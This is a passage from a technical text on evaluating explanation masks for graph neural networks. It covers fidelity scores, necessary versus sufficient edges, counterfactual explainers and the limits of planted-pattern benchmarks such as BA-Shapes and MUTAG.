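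The weight distributions for selected and unselected edges barely overlap. If their averages are 0.5 apart and an unselected edge should outweigh a selected one in only one of a thousand pairs, each distribution must have a standard deviation of about 0.11.

With PGExplainer, STORE raised the average AUC on all five datasets, for example from 53.3 to 77.4 on MUTAG and from 67.2 to 75.8 on BA-2motifs. The standard deviations on those two datasets were still about 19 and 23 points. With GNNExplainer, the average AUC rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points on four datasets and fell by 0.9 on Benzene.

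Retraining improved the masks when the edge weights followed the explainer's own selection, but not when they were random. In a comparison on three datasets, retraining with random weights that ignored the explanation gave AUCs of 63.1, 51.3 and 76.3, slightly below the 67.2, 53.3 and 78.4 without retraining. This suggests that STORE improves the masks largely by training the model to rely on the selected edges, rather than just by exposing it to fractional edges.

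The accuracy tests on MUTAG support this reading. The original model could stay accurate when the known pattern had low weights and the rest of the molecule had high ones, so it may have relied partly on the rest. After retraining, the model was accurate over a wider range of weights, especially when the known pattern had high weights and the rest had low ones. A mask that highlights the known pattern would get a high AUC for either model, even though it may be correct only for the retrained one.

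Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to retraining in general in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*. They argue that retraining produces a different model and can lead to misleading explanations. STORE's retraining loss also uses the true labels instead of the original model's predictions, so retraining can remove a mistake that the user wants to understand.

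Retraining also lets the mask encode the label, the risk that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X. In STORE, the selected edges stand out by their weights. If the explainer selects edges near the pattern in graphs with a house and far from it in graphs with a cycle, the new GNN could learn to tell the classes apart by where the heavy edges are.

A mask from an adapted model can still help the user choose which elements to examine in the original model. But to confirm that those elements matter, the user has to run the original model on a masked input, which reintroduces the distribution shift.

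## When does a mask show that an element is needed?

If a mask preserves a prediction, the model can make that prediction without any of the dropped elements. The model may still not need every element the mask keeps, because a dropped element may be able to take the place of a kept one. To find out whether the model needs an element, we have to remove only that element from the full input and run the model again.

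### Two models with two elements

Suppose an input has two elements, A and B, with mask values $a$ and $b$. One model, the either-model, computes the logit $10\max(a,b) - 5$, so A or B alone is enough for a positive prediction. Another, the both-model, computes $10\min(a,b) - 5$, so a positive prediction requires both elements. On the full input, where $a = b = 1$, both models output a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.993, so we can't distinguish them by their predictions on that input.

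We fit a mask to each model using GNNExplainer's loss with a size penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ and no entropy penalty. In the either-model, only the larger mask value affects the logit, so the size penalty lowers the smaller one to 0, and the larger one ends at 0.96. In the both-model, the smaller value determines the logit, so the two values rise together and end at 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 gives the hard masks in the table.

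| | Either-model | Both-model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | A alone, or B alone | A and B |
| Probability with only the mask's elements | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Probability without A | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Probability without B | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Probability without the mask's elements | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Probability without A and B | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both masks preserve the prediction. In the both-model, removing either element reverses the prediction. In the either-model, removing the element that the mask kept does not change the prediction, and whether the mask kept A or B depended only on the initial values. If the model added the two values instead of taking the maximum, with a logit of $10(a+b) - 5$, the size penalty would fix only their sum, so the mask could split 0.96 between A and B in any proportion.

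An element that belongs to every sufficient set is necessary. If removing it left the prediction unchanged, the rest of the input would be a sufficient set without it. The reverse, that a necessary element belongs to every sufficient set, holds only if adding elements to a sufficient set never changes the prediction. In that case, if a sufficient set lacked the element, we could add all the other elements without changing the prediction, so the element would not be necessary.

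The star graph used earlier to show hindsight bias violates this condition. The model checks whether red edges outnumber blue ones, and the graph has three red edges and two blue ones. Removing any one red edge lowers the score from 5 to −5, so all three are necessary, but the mask with the lowest loss keeps only one of them. A mask can therefore omit necessary elements as well as include unnecessary ones.

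### Importance by removal, losses that reward keeping

The GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers both explain importance in terms of removal. Ying and colleagues call a node a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the probability of the prediction. Luo and colleagues write that an edge belongs in the explanation if removing it dramatically changes the prediction, and is irrelevant otherwise.

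Neither method's loss tests this, because both losses reward a prediction that stays the same on the kept subgraph. The loss agrees with the stated criterion for the both-model but not for the either-model. In the either-model, A and B are both irrelevant by Luo and colleagues' criterion, since removing either one alone has no effect, but the loss forces the mask to keep one of them.

Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, found a related problem when they explained why a GNN considers two nodes similar. They tested each explanation by keeping the selected edges and, separately, by discarding them. For gradient scores, keeping and discarding the edges had clearly different effects on the similarity. For masks based on mutual information, the family that includes GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the effects overlapped much more. Similarity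 is a continuous score rather than a class, so this result may not carry over fully to classifiers.

### Two fidelity scores

Researchers usually measure need and sufficiency with a pair of fidelity scores. Let $S_i$ be the explanation for graph $G_i$ and $f(\cdot)$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Over $N$ explanations, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big]$$

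$\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is the drop in probability after removing the explanation, so a high value suggests that the explanation is necessary. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is the drop when the model receives only the explanation, so a value near 0 means that the explanation is sufficient. A common variant counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the drop in probability.

For the masks in the table, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0 in each model. $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0 in the either-model and 0.987 in the both-model, so $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ identifies the mask whose elements the model does not need.

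But $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ applies to the explanation as a whole. If we report A and B together as the explanation of the either-model, the scores are 0.987 and 0, the same as in the both-model, although neither element is necessary. Adding irrelevant elements doesn't worsen the scores. The entire input gets perfect scores whenever the model changes its answer on an empty input. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* warns that fidelity scores can favour redundant explanations, so a fair comparison has to use explanations of equal size.

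Papers also use the same names for different scores. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two formulas, so its $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ measures whether the explanation alone preserves the prediction. Other papers use "fidelity" for the share of predictions that stay the same after the removal, so a low value shows that the removed elements were needed. Readers have to check the formula before they compare numbers from different papers.

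A fidelity score can also depend on how edges are removed, because deleting an edge from the graph and silencing its message can have different effects in a GCN or GATv2. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to compute one ranking of edges for each operation, then scored both rankings under both operations. They removed between 10% and 50% of the edges and measured how far the logit fell. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, each ranking caused the larger fall under the operation that had produced it. The outcome could also change if they measured the probability instead of the logit, or removed both directions of an undirected edge together. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports these choices.

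### GraphFramEx's combined score

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combined the two scores into one, which they call the characterization score:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the score is the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$, which is low whenever either is low. An explanation with $\mathrm{Fid}_+ = 0.2$ and $\mathrm{Fid}_- = 0.1$ scores 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.55. If we count changes of class, the mask for the either-model scores 0 and the mask for the both-model scores 1.

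Amara and colleagues compared twelve explanation methods on ten real datasets for node classification, using explanations of ten edges. Most methods returned sufficient explanations, with $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ close to 0, but few returned necessary ones. Only three methods exceeded a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0.6 in at least one of the four test settings, and none of the three learns a mask. One uses gradients, one ranks edges by their distance from the explained node, and Occlusion removes each edge in turn and measures the effect. A GCN still uses a node's own features when edges are removed, so some of these predictions may have depended on few edges. Sufficient explanations would then be easy to find, and necessary ones rare.

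The results were different for a model that detected fraud in a 289,000-node graph of eBay transactions. GNNExplainer was by far the best method there, and its explanations were both sufficient and necessary. Amara and colleagues suggest that it benefited from fitting separate masks to edges and node features. They explained only frauds that the model had classified correctly, so the result doesn't cover false alarms. In a separate comparison on five public datasets, the methods generally scored lower when explaining wrong predictions than correct ones.

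Researchers still use this protocol. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) applies it at equal explanation sizes, but uses the scores only to compare methods because removing elements can cause a distribution shift.

### Fidelity scores that remove less

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes both scores for relying on the model to work properly on whatever remains after a removal. Its robust versions delete only a random part of the explanation to test whether the explanation is necessary, or a random part of the rest of the graph to test whether it is sufficient. The masked graph then stays closer to the original, and the score is an average over many random deletions.

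In the 26-edge example from the previous section, six pattern edges each added 1 to the logit, 20 base edges each added 0.4, and the model subtracted 10. Keeping only the pattern gives a probability of 0.018, so the correct explanation scores badly on the ordinary $\mathrm{Fid}_-$. If we keep the pattern and delete only two of the 20 base edges, the logit is 3.2 and the probability is 0.961.

Now suppose the explanation wrongly consists of six base edges. Deleting two of the other 20 edges at random removes 0.6 pattern edges on average, which gives an average logit of 2.84 and a probability of about 0.94. The correct explanation still scores better, but by less than 0.02. Gentle deletions cause less distribution shift, but they also make good and bad explanations harder to tell apart.

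Even with robust scores, a sufficient subgraph may not be needed. Zheng and colleagues define a good explanation as a small subgraph that leaves the rest of the graph with almost no further information about the prediction. In the either-model, A alone meets this definition. One of their theorems, which relates explainable models to explainable tasks, assumes that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation. The either-model violates this assumption because A explains an input with only A, B explains an input with only B, and the full input contains both.

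Di Mauro and colleagues mention two alternatives that change the model instead. GInX-Eval retrains the model on graphs with elements removed, and F-Fidelity fine-tunes it. Both therefore have the drawback of retraining described in the previous section.

### Masks fitted to change the prediction

Another approach is to build the removal into the loss. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a prediction. Such a set is a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For an explained node with the original label $\hat{y}$, the loss is

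$$\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction unchanged}]\cdot\log P(\hat{y} \mid P \odot A) + \beta\,\big(\text{number of deleted edges}\big)$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph and $P$ is a hard mask. Minimising the first term lowers the probability of the original label. Once the prediction changes, this term disappears and only the cost of deletions remains.

The search starts with every edge in place and repeats three steps:

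1. Pass the adjustable numbers through a sigmoid and round the results at 0.5 to get the hard mask.
2. Run the original GNN on the remaining edges. If the prediction has changed and no earlier success deleted fewer edges, store this set of deletions.
3. Update the adjustable numbers by gradient descent.

In the experiments, 500 repetitions with $\beta = 0.5$ worked best. The method recomputes each node's neighbour count, so it tests real deletions rather than silenced messages. It also leaves the node's own features in place.

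Lucic and colleagues compared these deletions with removing GNNExplainer's top edges. They used a three-layer GCN and made GNNExplainer's subgraph the same size as the planted pattern.

| Dataset | Edges deleted by CF-GNNExplainer | Predictions unchanged | GNNExplainer's edges deleted | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 2.1 | 21% | 6 | 55% |
| Tree-Grid | 1.5 | 7% | 11.8 | 35% |
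| BA-Shapes | 2.4 | 39% | 6 | 82% |

On BA-Shapes, deleting the six edges that GNNExplainer ranked as most important left 82% of the predictions unchanged. Lucic and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer was not designed to find edges whose removal changes a prediction, but the result shows how often its top edges fail that test. For nodes inside a planted pattern, CF-GNNExplainer deleted only edges of that pattern in at least 94% of its explanations.

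A counterfactual explanation is informative because it is small. A changed prediction alone is weak evidence that the deleted elements are needed, because a large enough deletion will often change the prediction. Random search changed the prediction for every node on all three datasets, but on BA-Shapes it deleted 503 edges on average.

Larger deletions do not always have larger effects. Lucic and colleagues also tried deleting all the edges in a node's immediate neighbourhood. On the two tree datasets, this never changed the prediction for a node inside a pattern, although CF-GNNExplainer found small deletions that did. The model apparently assigns isolated nodes to a pattern by default. A test that removes only large groups of edges could therefore miss edges needed for the prediction.

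Counterfactual masks can also miss elements, but in the opposite case from GNNExplainer. In the either-model, changing the prediction requires deleting both A and B, so the counterfactual mask includes both. In the both-model, deleting one element is enough, so the mask includes only A or only B, although both are necessary.

*RACE* (2026) replaces gradient descent with an exact search in graphs with several edge types. It finds the smallest set of edge types whose deletion changes the prediction, or reports that no such set exists. It then narrows this set to individual edges until restoring any one edge would bring back the original prediction. Every deletion in the final set is therefore needed, which gradient descent can't guarantee.

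Deleting edges can't change some predictions, for example if the model gives the same answer when there are no edges. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* notes that CF-GNNExplainer and another early method, RCExplainer, consider only deletions, while several newer methods also add edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) searches for both deletions and additions, using techniques from attacks designed to fool GNNs. An added edge shows what the graph would need for a different prediction, but it doesn't show that the model needed any existing edge.

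### Masks fitted to preserve and to change

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, put both goals into one loss. Their method, CF² (for counterfactual and factual reasoning), asks that the kept elements preserve the prediction and that the remaining ones fail to. For an edge mask $m$, it minimises

$$\sum_e m_e + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)L_c\big)$$

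with

$$L_f = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + P(y' \mid m) - P(\hat{y} \mid m)\big), \qquad L_c = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + P(\hat{y} \mid 1-m) - P(y' \mid 1-m)\big)$$

Here $y'$ is the most likely label other than the original label $\hat{y}$, and $\gamma$ is a margin of 0.5. $L_f$ is zero when $\hat{y}$ leads $y'$ by at least $\gamma$ on the kept elements, and $L_c$ is zero when $\hat{y}$ trails $y'$ by at least $\gamma$ on the remaining elements. The experiments used a weight of $\alpha = 0.6$, which slightly favours preserving the prediction.

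In the either-model, keeping only A gives $L_f = 0$, but B alone still produces the original prediction, so $L_c$ is 1.49. Adding B to the mask costs one unit of size and lowers the loss by $0.4 \times 1.49\,\lambda$, or about $0.6\lambda$. Tan and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 20 and 1,000, so CF² would keep both elements. It also keeps both in the both-model:

| Mask fitted to | Either-model | Both-model |
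|---|---|---|
| Preserve the prediction | Keeps A or B | Keeps A and B |
| Change the prediction | Deletes A and B | Deletes A or B |
| Do both | Selects A and B | Selects A and B |

CF² finds all the relevant elements in both cases. Its mask doesn't show whether they are substitutes or work only together, but removing them one at a time does.

Tan and colleagues measured how often removing the explanation changed the predicted class (the probability of necessity) and how often the explanation alone preserved it (the probability of sufficiency). These are $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$, computed from changes in the predicted class instead of changes in its probability. The table shows three of their datasets. Mutag₀ is a subset of 2,301 molecules in which a nitro group on a benzene ring determines the label, and NCI1 contains compounds tested against lung cancer.

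| Dataset and method | Changed without the explanation | Preserved by it alone | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag₀, GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 15.0 |
| Mutag₀, CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 |
| Mutag₀, CF² | 97.4% | 100.0% | 15.0 |
| BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer | 72.2% | 45.6% | 6.0 |
| BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer | 75.3% | 41.1% | 5.8 |
| BA-Shapes, CF² | 76.7% | 68.2% | 6.2 |
| NCI1, GNNExplainer | 92.1% | 62.2% | 15.0 |
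| NCI1, CF-GNNExplainer | 97.1% | 31.4% | 7.8 |
| NCI1, CF² | 100.0% | 63.8% | 17.7 |

The figures for Mutag₀ fit the both-model. Breaking the nitro pattern anywhere changes the prediction, so CF-GNNExplainer can succeed by removing only a fragment that would never produce the prediction on its own. CF² did well on both tests, but its explanations contained almost half of the average molecule's 32.5 edges. Deleting a random half of a molecule might also change many predictions, and the comparison included no random baseline to check this.

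The two counterfactual papers also report different results for GNNExplainer. Deleting the six edges it ranked highest on BA-Shapes changed 72% of the predictions for Tan and colleagues but only 18% for Lucic and colleagues. Both groups used three-layer GCNs, so the difference may come from the particular trained models or from the nodes they tested. A method's removal score on one model is a poor guide to its score on another.

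Tan and colleagues also checked whether the harmonic mean of their two percentages could replace a comparison with planted patterns. On all three datasets with known patterns, it ranked the methods in the same order as the $F_1$ score. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the comparison included only four methods.

### What happens when GraphMask's kept edges go

GraphMask's loss rewards sufficiency, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues then ran a removal test. They applied GraphMask to the question-answering model described earlier and to two models for semantic role labelling, the task of identifying the arguments of a verb or noun, such as who did something and to whom. One role-labelling model combines a GNN with an LSTM, a network that processes the words of a sentence in order, and the other uses only a GNN.

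GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in the combined model and 16% in the GNN-only model, compared with 27% of the edges in question answering. Schlichtkrull and colleagues then removed random portions of what GraphMask had kept.

| Messages in use | Question answering, accuracy | Role labelling with LSTM, $F_1$ | Role labelling, GNN only, $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
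| All that GraphMask kept | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| Three quarters of those | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| Half of those | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| A quarter of those | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

In question answering, dropping the 73% of edges that GraphMask marked as superfluous lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but dropping a random quarter of the kept edges, about 7% of all edges, lowered it by 3.4. The kept edges therefore include many that the model needs. Accuracy over a whole dataset can't show which edges those are, and some of the kept edges may have substitutes.

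The size of an accuracy drop doesn't directly measure need either. Removing every first-layer message in the earlier test left an accuracy of 33.1, well below the 45.2 left after removing all the edges GraphMask had kept in all three layers. If damage simply added up, removing only first-layer messages, the smaller intervention, could not do more harm. Later layers may respond badly to inputs they never received in training, or the two tests may have replaced the missing messages differently.

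The role-labelling models have their own gates, which multiply every message by a number between 0 and 1. The average gate value was 0.16. Dropping the messages whose gate was more than one standard deviation below average removed only 42% of the edges but lowered $F_1$ by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages in the combined model and lowered $F_1$ by half a point. The model's gates mostly adjust the scale of messages, and a low gate value does not mean that a message is unimportant.

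The question-answering study also shows how substitutes can hide an edge type's importance. In an earlier ablation test, the model's developers had found only a marginal benefit from coreference edges, which a language tool adds between mentions of the same entity. GraphMask kept some of these edges, all in the first layer, and they rarely coincided with edges between identical names. If either a matching name or a coreference edge is enough, as in the either-model, removing all coreference edges harms only the cases without a matching name. The edges then look nearly useless when results are averaged over the dataset. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the small overlap between the two edge types among the kept edges. Removing coreference edges only in the cases without a matching name would test it directly.

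Kept edges also need a comparison before they can support a claim about how a model works. In 99.7% of the questions, at least one kept edge led to the predicted answer, but this doesn't show that the model follows a path from the query to that answer. Kept edges connected the query to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, so the GNN sends evidence to the wrong candidates almost as often as to the one it predicts.

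### Removal tests in recent applications

*PROVEX* (2025) uses GNNExplainer to explain alerts from an intrusion detection system. The system analyses provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections interact. Removing the explanation lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, while keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.15. These figures suggest that the rest of the graph rarely contained a full substitute, as it would in the either-model. Both tests treated the explanation as a whole, so an analyst still can't conclude that every highlighted edge was needed.

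The 2026 study of suspicious edges in a messaging network, described earlier, included a random baseline. Removing random edges had two thirds of the effect of removing the per-instance mask's top edges. Without the baseline, that two thirds would also have looked like evidence for the mask.

### A procedure for testing need

A user can turn a mask into evidence of need as follows:

1. Fit the mask and apply a threshold that was fixed in advance.
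2. Run the model on the kept elements alone. If the prediction changes, the explanation is not sufficient, and the threshold or the mask needs correcting.
3. Remove each kept element from the full input, one at a time. Every element whose removal changes the prediction is necessary.
4. Remove the kept elements in pairs and larger groups, and then all together.
5. If the prediction survives even that, fit a new mask to the remaining input to look for a substitute.
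6. Remove random sets of the same size, and compare how far the probability falls.
7. Repeat the procedure with new random starts of the mask.

For an explanation of ten edges, testing each edge, each pair and all ten together takes 56 runs of the model, while testing every possible combination would take 1,023.

The bank graph, in which no single edge is necessary, shows why step 5 is useful. The mask kept the route D→A→T, but removing that route still leaves a fraud probability of 0.881. A new mask fitted to the remaining edges keeps the route from E through B. Removing both routes lowers the probability to 0.119, so the fraud prediction requires at least one of the two routes but neither in particular.

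In such a case, step 6 can show that the mask does worse than a random choice. The five edges form ten pairs, and four of them break both routes and change the prediction. A random pair therefore changes it 40% of the time, while the pair chosen by the mask never does. Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison on several datasets, using random scores for every edge. Most explanation methods did better than random, but DeepLift, which doesn't fit a mask, did worse on two of the synthetic datasets.

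Random sets should resemble the explanation in more than size. If the explanation is a connected group of edges next to the explained node, the comparison should use random connected groups at the same distance, rather than scattered edges three steps away. Removing these groups causes a more similar distribution shift, so a larger fall in the model's output when the explanation is removed is better evidence that its edges are needed. If the explanation were just another random group, it would have a one in 20 chance of causing a larger fall than all of 19 others.

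Rerunning the optimization from new random starts can reveal substitutes that don't show up in a single mask. In the either-model, some runs would keep A and others B. An element that appears in every run is a good candidate for step 3, but this doesn't prove that it is needed, because a limited number of runs may all miss the same alternative. For point clouds, the procedure tests only whether a point's presence matters. Testing whether its position matters requires moving the point.

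## Do learned masks find the right elements, and the same ones each time?

Learned masks often rank planted patterns highly, but their scores vary with the dataset, the trained model and the random start. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), GNNExplainer ranked a node from the planted pattern above a node from outside it 94% of the time on one dataset and 72% on another, with standard deviations of 11 and 19 points over five seeds. A low score can mean that the mask misrepresents the model, or that the model doesn't use the pattern. Repeated runs can also select different elements for the same prediction, and evaluating a single mask can't reveal this.

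### The standard tests

In most tests, researchers plant a pattern in a synthetic graph, and that pattern determines the labels. Ying and colleagues introduced four such datasets for node classification, and Luo and colleagues added BA-2motifs for graph classification. Both groups also used MUTAG, a dataset of molecules.

| Dataset | Base | Pattern | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Random graph of 300 nodes | 80 houses with five nodes each | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
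| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs | The same houses | Position and community |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree with eight levels | Cycles of six nodes | Inside or outside a cycle |
| Tree-Grid | The same tree | 80 grids of three by three nodes | Inside or outside a grid |
| BA-2motifs | One small random graph per input | A house or a five-node cycle | Which pattern the graph contains |
| MUTAG | Molecules | NH₂ and NO₂ groups | Whether the molecule causes mutations |

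"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph in which a few nodes have many more neighbours than the rest. Ying and colleagues also add random edges to BA-Shapes, one for every ten nodes.

The usual score is the AUC over edges, with pattern edges counted as correct and all others as wrong. A mask can score high even if it explains little about the model. Suppose a node's computation graph has six pattern edges, ten other edges close to the node and 100 distant ones. If a mask ranks the distant edges last and orders the 16 close edges at random, it ranks the pattern edge higher in all 600 comparisons with distant edges and, on average, in half of the 60 comparisons with other close edges, which gives an AUC of 95.5. A rule that ranks edges by their distance from the node, without running the model, would score about as well. An AUC for node classification should therefore be compared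 with a distance-rule baseline.

Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer's accuracy was on average 17.1% higher than that of gradients and attention weights. The largest gain was 43.0%, on Tree-Grid. A year later, Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer improved the AUC by up to 13.0% in node classification and 24.7% in graph classification. Both of these gains are percentages of the best competing score. Since an AUC cannot exceed 100, that score was at most about 80 where PGExplainer gained 24.7%.

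Both papers trained a single GNN per dataset. Luo and colleagues ran PGExplainer ten times on the same GNN, so their standard deviations don't include the differences between trained models. Chen, Ni and colleagues used ten separately trained GNNs in their 2025 retest and showed how large those differences can be.

The choice of settings can also affect the scores. Luo and colleagues obtained some higher scores in a second experiment, where they tuned the settings on validation data. If that tuning relied on the planted patterns, users could not repeat it on real data.

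### Comparisons from 2026

*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* introduces AMIGA, a model whose output is a sum of contributions, so the contributions explain the output exactly. The table compares it with two other additive models, GNAN and G-NAMRFF, and with two post-hoc methods applied to a GIN. The scores are AUCs over nodes, in percent.

| Model and explanation | BA-Reg 1 | BA-Reg 2 |
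|---|---|---|
| GIN, GNNExplainer | 94 ± 11 | 72 ± 19 |
| GIN, integrated gradients | 88 ± 11 | 22 ± 11 |
| GNAN | 71 ± 12 | 45 ± 16 |
| G-NAMRFF | 50 ± 11 | 54 ± 8 |
| AMIGA | 99 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 |

GNNExplainer came second on both datasets and was much better than integrated gradients on BA-Reg 2. But the rows describe four different models. GNAN's contributions add up exactly to its output, as AMIGA's do, yet GNAN scores 45 on BA-Reg 2. An explanation can therefore have a low AUC because it accurately describes a model that relies on the wrong nodes, and GNNExplainer's 72 may partly reflect what the GIN learned.

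Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid planted patterns because they argue that an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour, which may differ from the true cause of the labels. They compared eight methods on about two million explanations, using two-layer GCN and GAT models on five datasets. Every method had to score both edges and features, handle both classification and regression, and have an open-source licence. These conditions excluded PGExplainer.

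Their measure of faithfulness is pertinence. It deletes edges one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output $C_{\mathrm{del}}(k)$ after $k$ deletions. It then deletes edges in a random order to obtain $C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)$, and counts how often the ranking does more damage:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[C_{\mathrm{del}}(k) < C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)\big]$$

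The final score averages $p$ over many random orders. For features, the test replaces values with those of a typical example that has a different prediction. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, is the comparison here because it did best overall.

| Task | Edges: GNNExplainer | Edges: GraphMask | Edges: Input×Gradient | Features: GNNExplainer | Features: GraphMask | Features: Input×Gradient |
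|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Node regression | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Edge classification | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

GNNExplainer ranked features well in classification, but its edge rankings were close to the nominal chance level of 0.5. The true chance level is lower because ties count as failures. If two orders give the same output in 20% of the steps, a random ranking scores 0.40 on average. GNNExplainer's 0.54 may therefore be somewhat better than chance, but ties cannot explain why Input×Gradient scored so much higher on the same predictions.

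The test also favours methods that look for necessary edges, whereas GNNExplainer's loss rewards sufficient ones. The gap looks smaller when measured by the number of deletions needed to change the prediction. In node classification, the average was 43 with GNNExplainer's ranking and 38 with Input×Gradient's, although the benchmark stopped counting at 100.

Nerini and colleagues attribute the low scores to GNNExplainer and GraphMask having no access to the model's internals and so having to rely on random perturbations. This cannot be the reason, because both methods send gradients through the model, and GraphMask's gates also take the model's hidden representations as input. Unfinished optimisation and a loss with a different goal are more likely causes.

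The benchmark paper advises against using GraphMask at all, but its results may not apply to the amortised version. Each explanation in the benchmark took between 3.4 and 12.4 seconds on average, depending on the task, whereas a trained generator needs little more than two runs of the model. These times suggest that the benchmark fitted the gates to each prediction separately. Fitting them this way sharply lowered GraphMask's recall in the star experiment.

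### Using an explanation to train a new model

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes a different test. If an explanation contains the true cause of a label, a model that concentrates on it should also work on unfamiliar graphs. The method turns each explainer's output into a set of important nodes and trains a new GNN with a penalty on gradients from all other nodes. It then tests the guided GNN on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight or in the number of planted patterns. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain over an ordinary GNN:

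$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

If guidance raises the accuracy on unfamiliar graphs from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5%.

The study used 11,200 trained models, covering eight explainers, four architectures and four datasets, two synthetic (TRIANGLE and PENTAGON) and two molecular. Guiding GAT models with the correct patterns gave a positive score in all 32 main results, from 0.01% to 10.58%. Guiding GIN models this way sometimes worsened performance on one of the molecular datasets. On the mutagenicity molecules, most explainers helped less than the correct patterns did, and Input×Gradient lowered performance in two of four settings.

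On TRIANGLE, many explainers scored exactly zero, but these scores are weak evidence about their masks. The method selects the top 30% of nodes in each graph, then finds the connected subgraph of at least three nodes that appears most often in these selections. For many explainers, that subgraph was a simple path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so the method marked every node as important. This left the penalty with no nodes to act on, so the guided model was the same as an ordinary one. PGExplainer and plain gradients avoided this problem in three of the four settings and achieved gains.

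Small positive scores are also weak evidence, because each reported score is the best of three test results. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent and equally likely to be above or below zero, the best one would still be positive seven times out of eight.

EGS and pertinence can rank the same explainer differently without contradicting each other. A mask that correctly highlights a misleading clue the model relies on should have high pertinence and low EGS. That mask would help someone checking a deployed model, but not a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity.

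### Why a planted pattern can be the wrong reference

For the MUTAG molecules, the same mask can be judged right or wrong depending on the choice of reference. Ying and colleagues counted GNNExplainer as successful when it highlighted carbon rings along with NH₂ and NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues noted that carbon rings occur in molecules of both classes, so they treated the rings as background and criticised GNNExplainer for including them. Neither reference establishes what a given GNN uses, since a model could respond to an NO₂ group only when it is attached to a ring.

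Even in synthetic data, a model can classify every graph correctly without using the whole pattern. In BA-2motifs, for example, a house contains one triangle, formed by its roof, and a five-node cycle contains none. If the base graphs contain no triangles, a model could compute the logit $10t - 5$ for "house", where $t$ is the number of triangles, and it would give the correct class a probability of 0.993 for every graph.

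The correct explanation for a house is then the three edges of the triangle. If the base has 20 edges and the mask ranks the triangle edges first and all the others at random, the triangle edges rank above the base edges in all 60 comparisons. The other three pattern edges do so in half of theirs, which gives an AUC of 75. For a cycle, the model predicts "cycle" by default, so no edge supports the prediction and the AUC is about 50. Correct explanations of this model would therefore average only 62.5, while a mask that highlighted both complete patterns would score 100 despite being wrong about the model.

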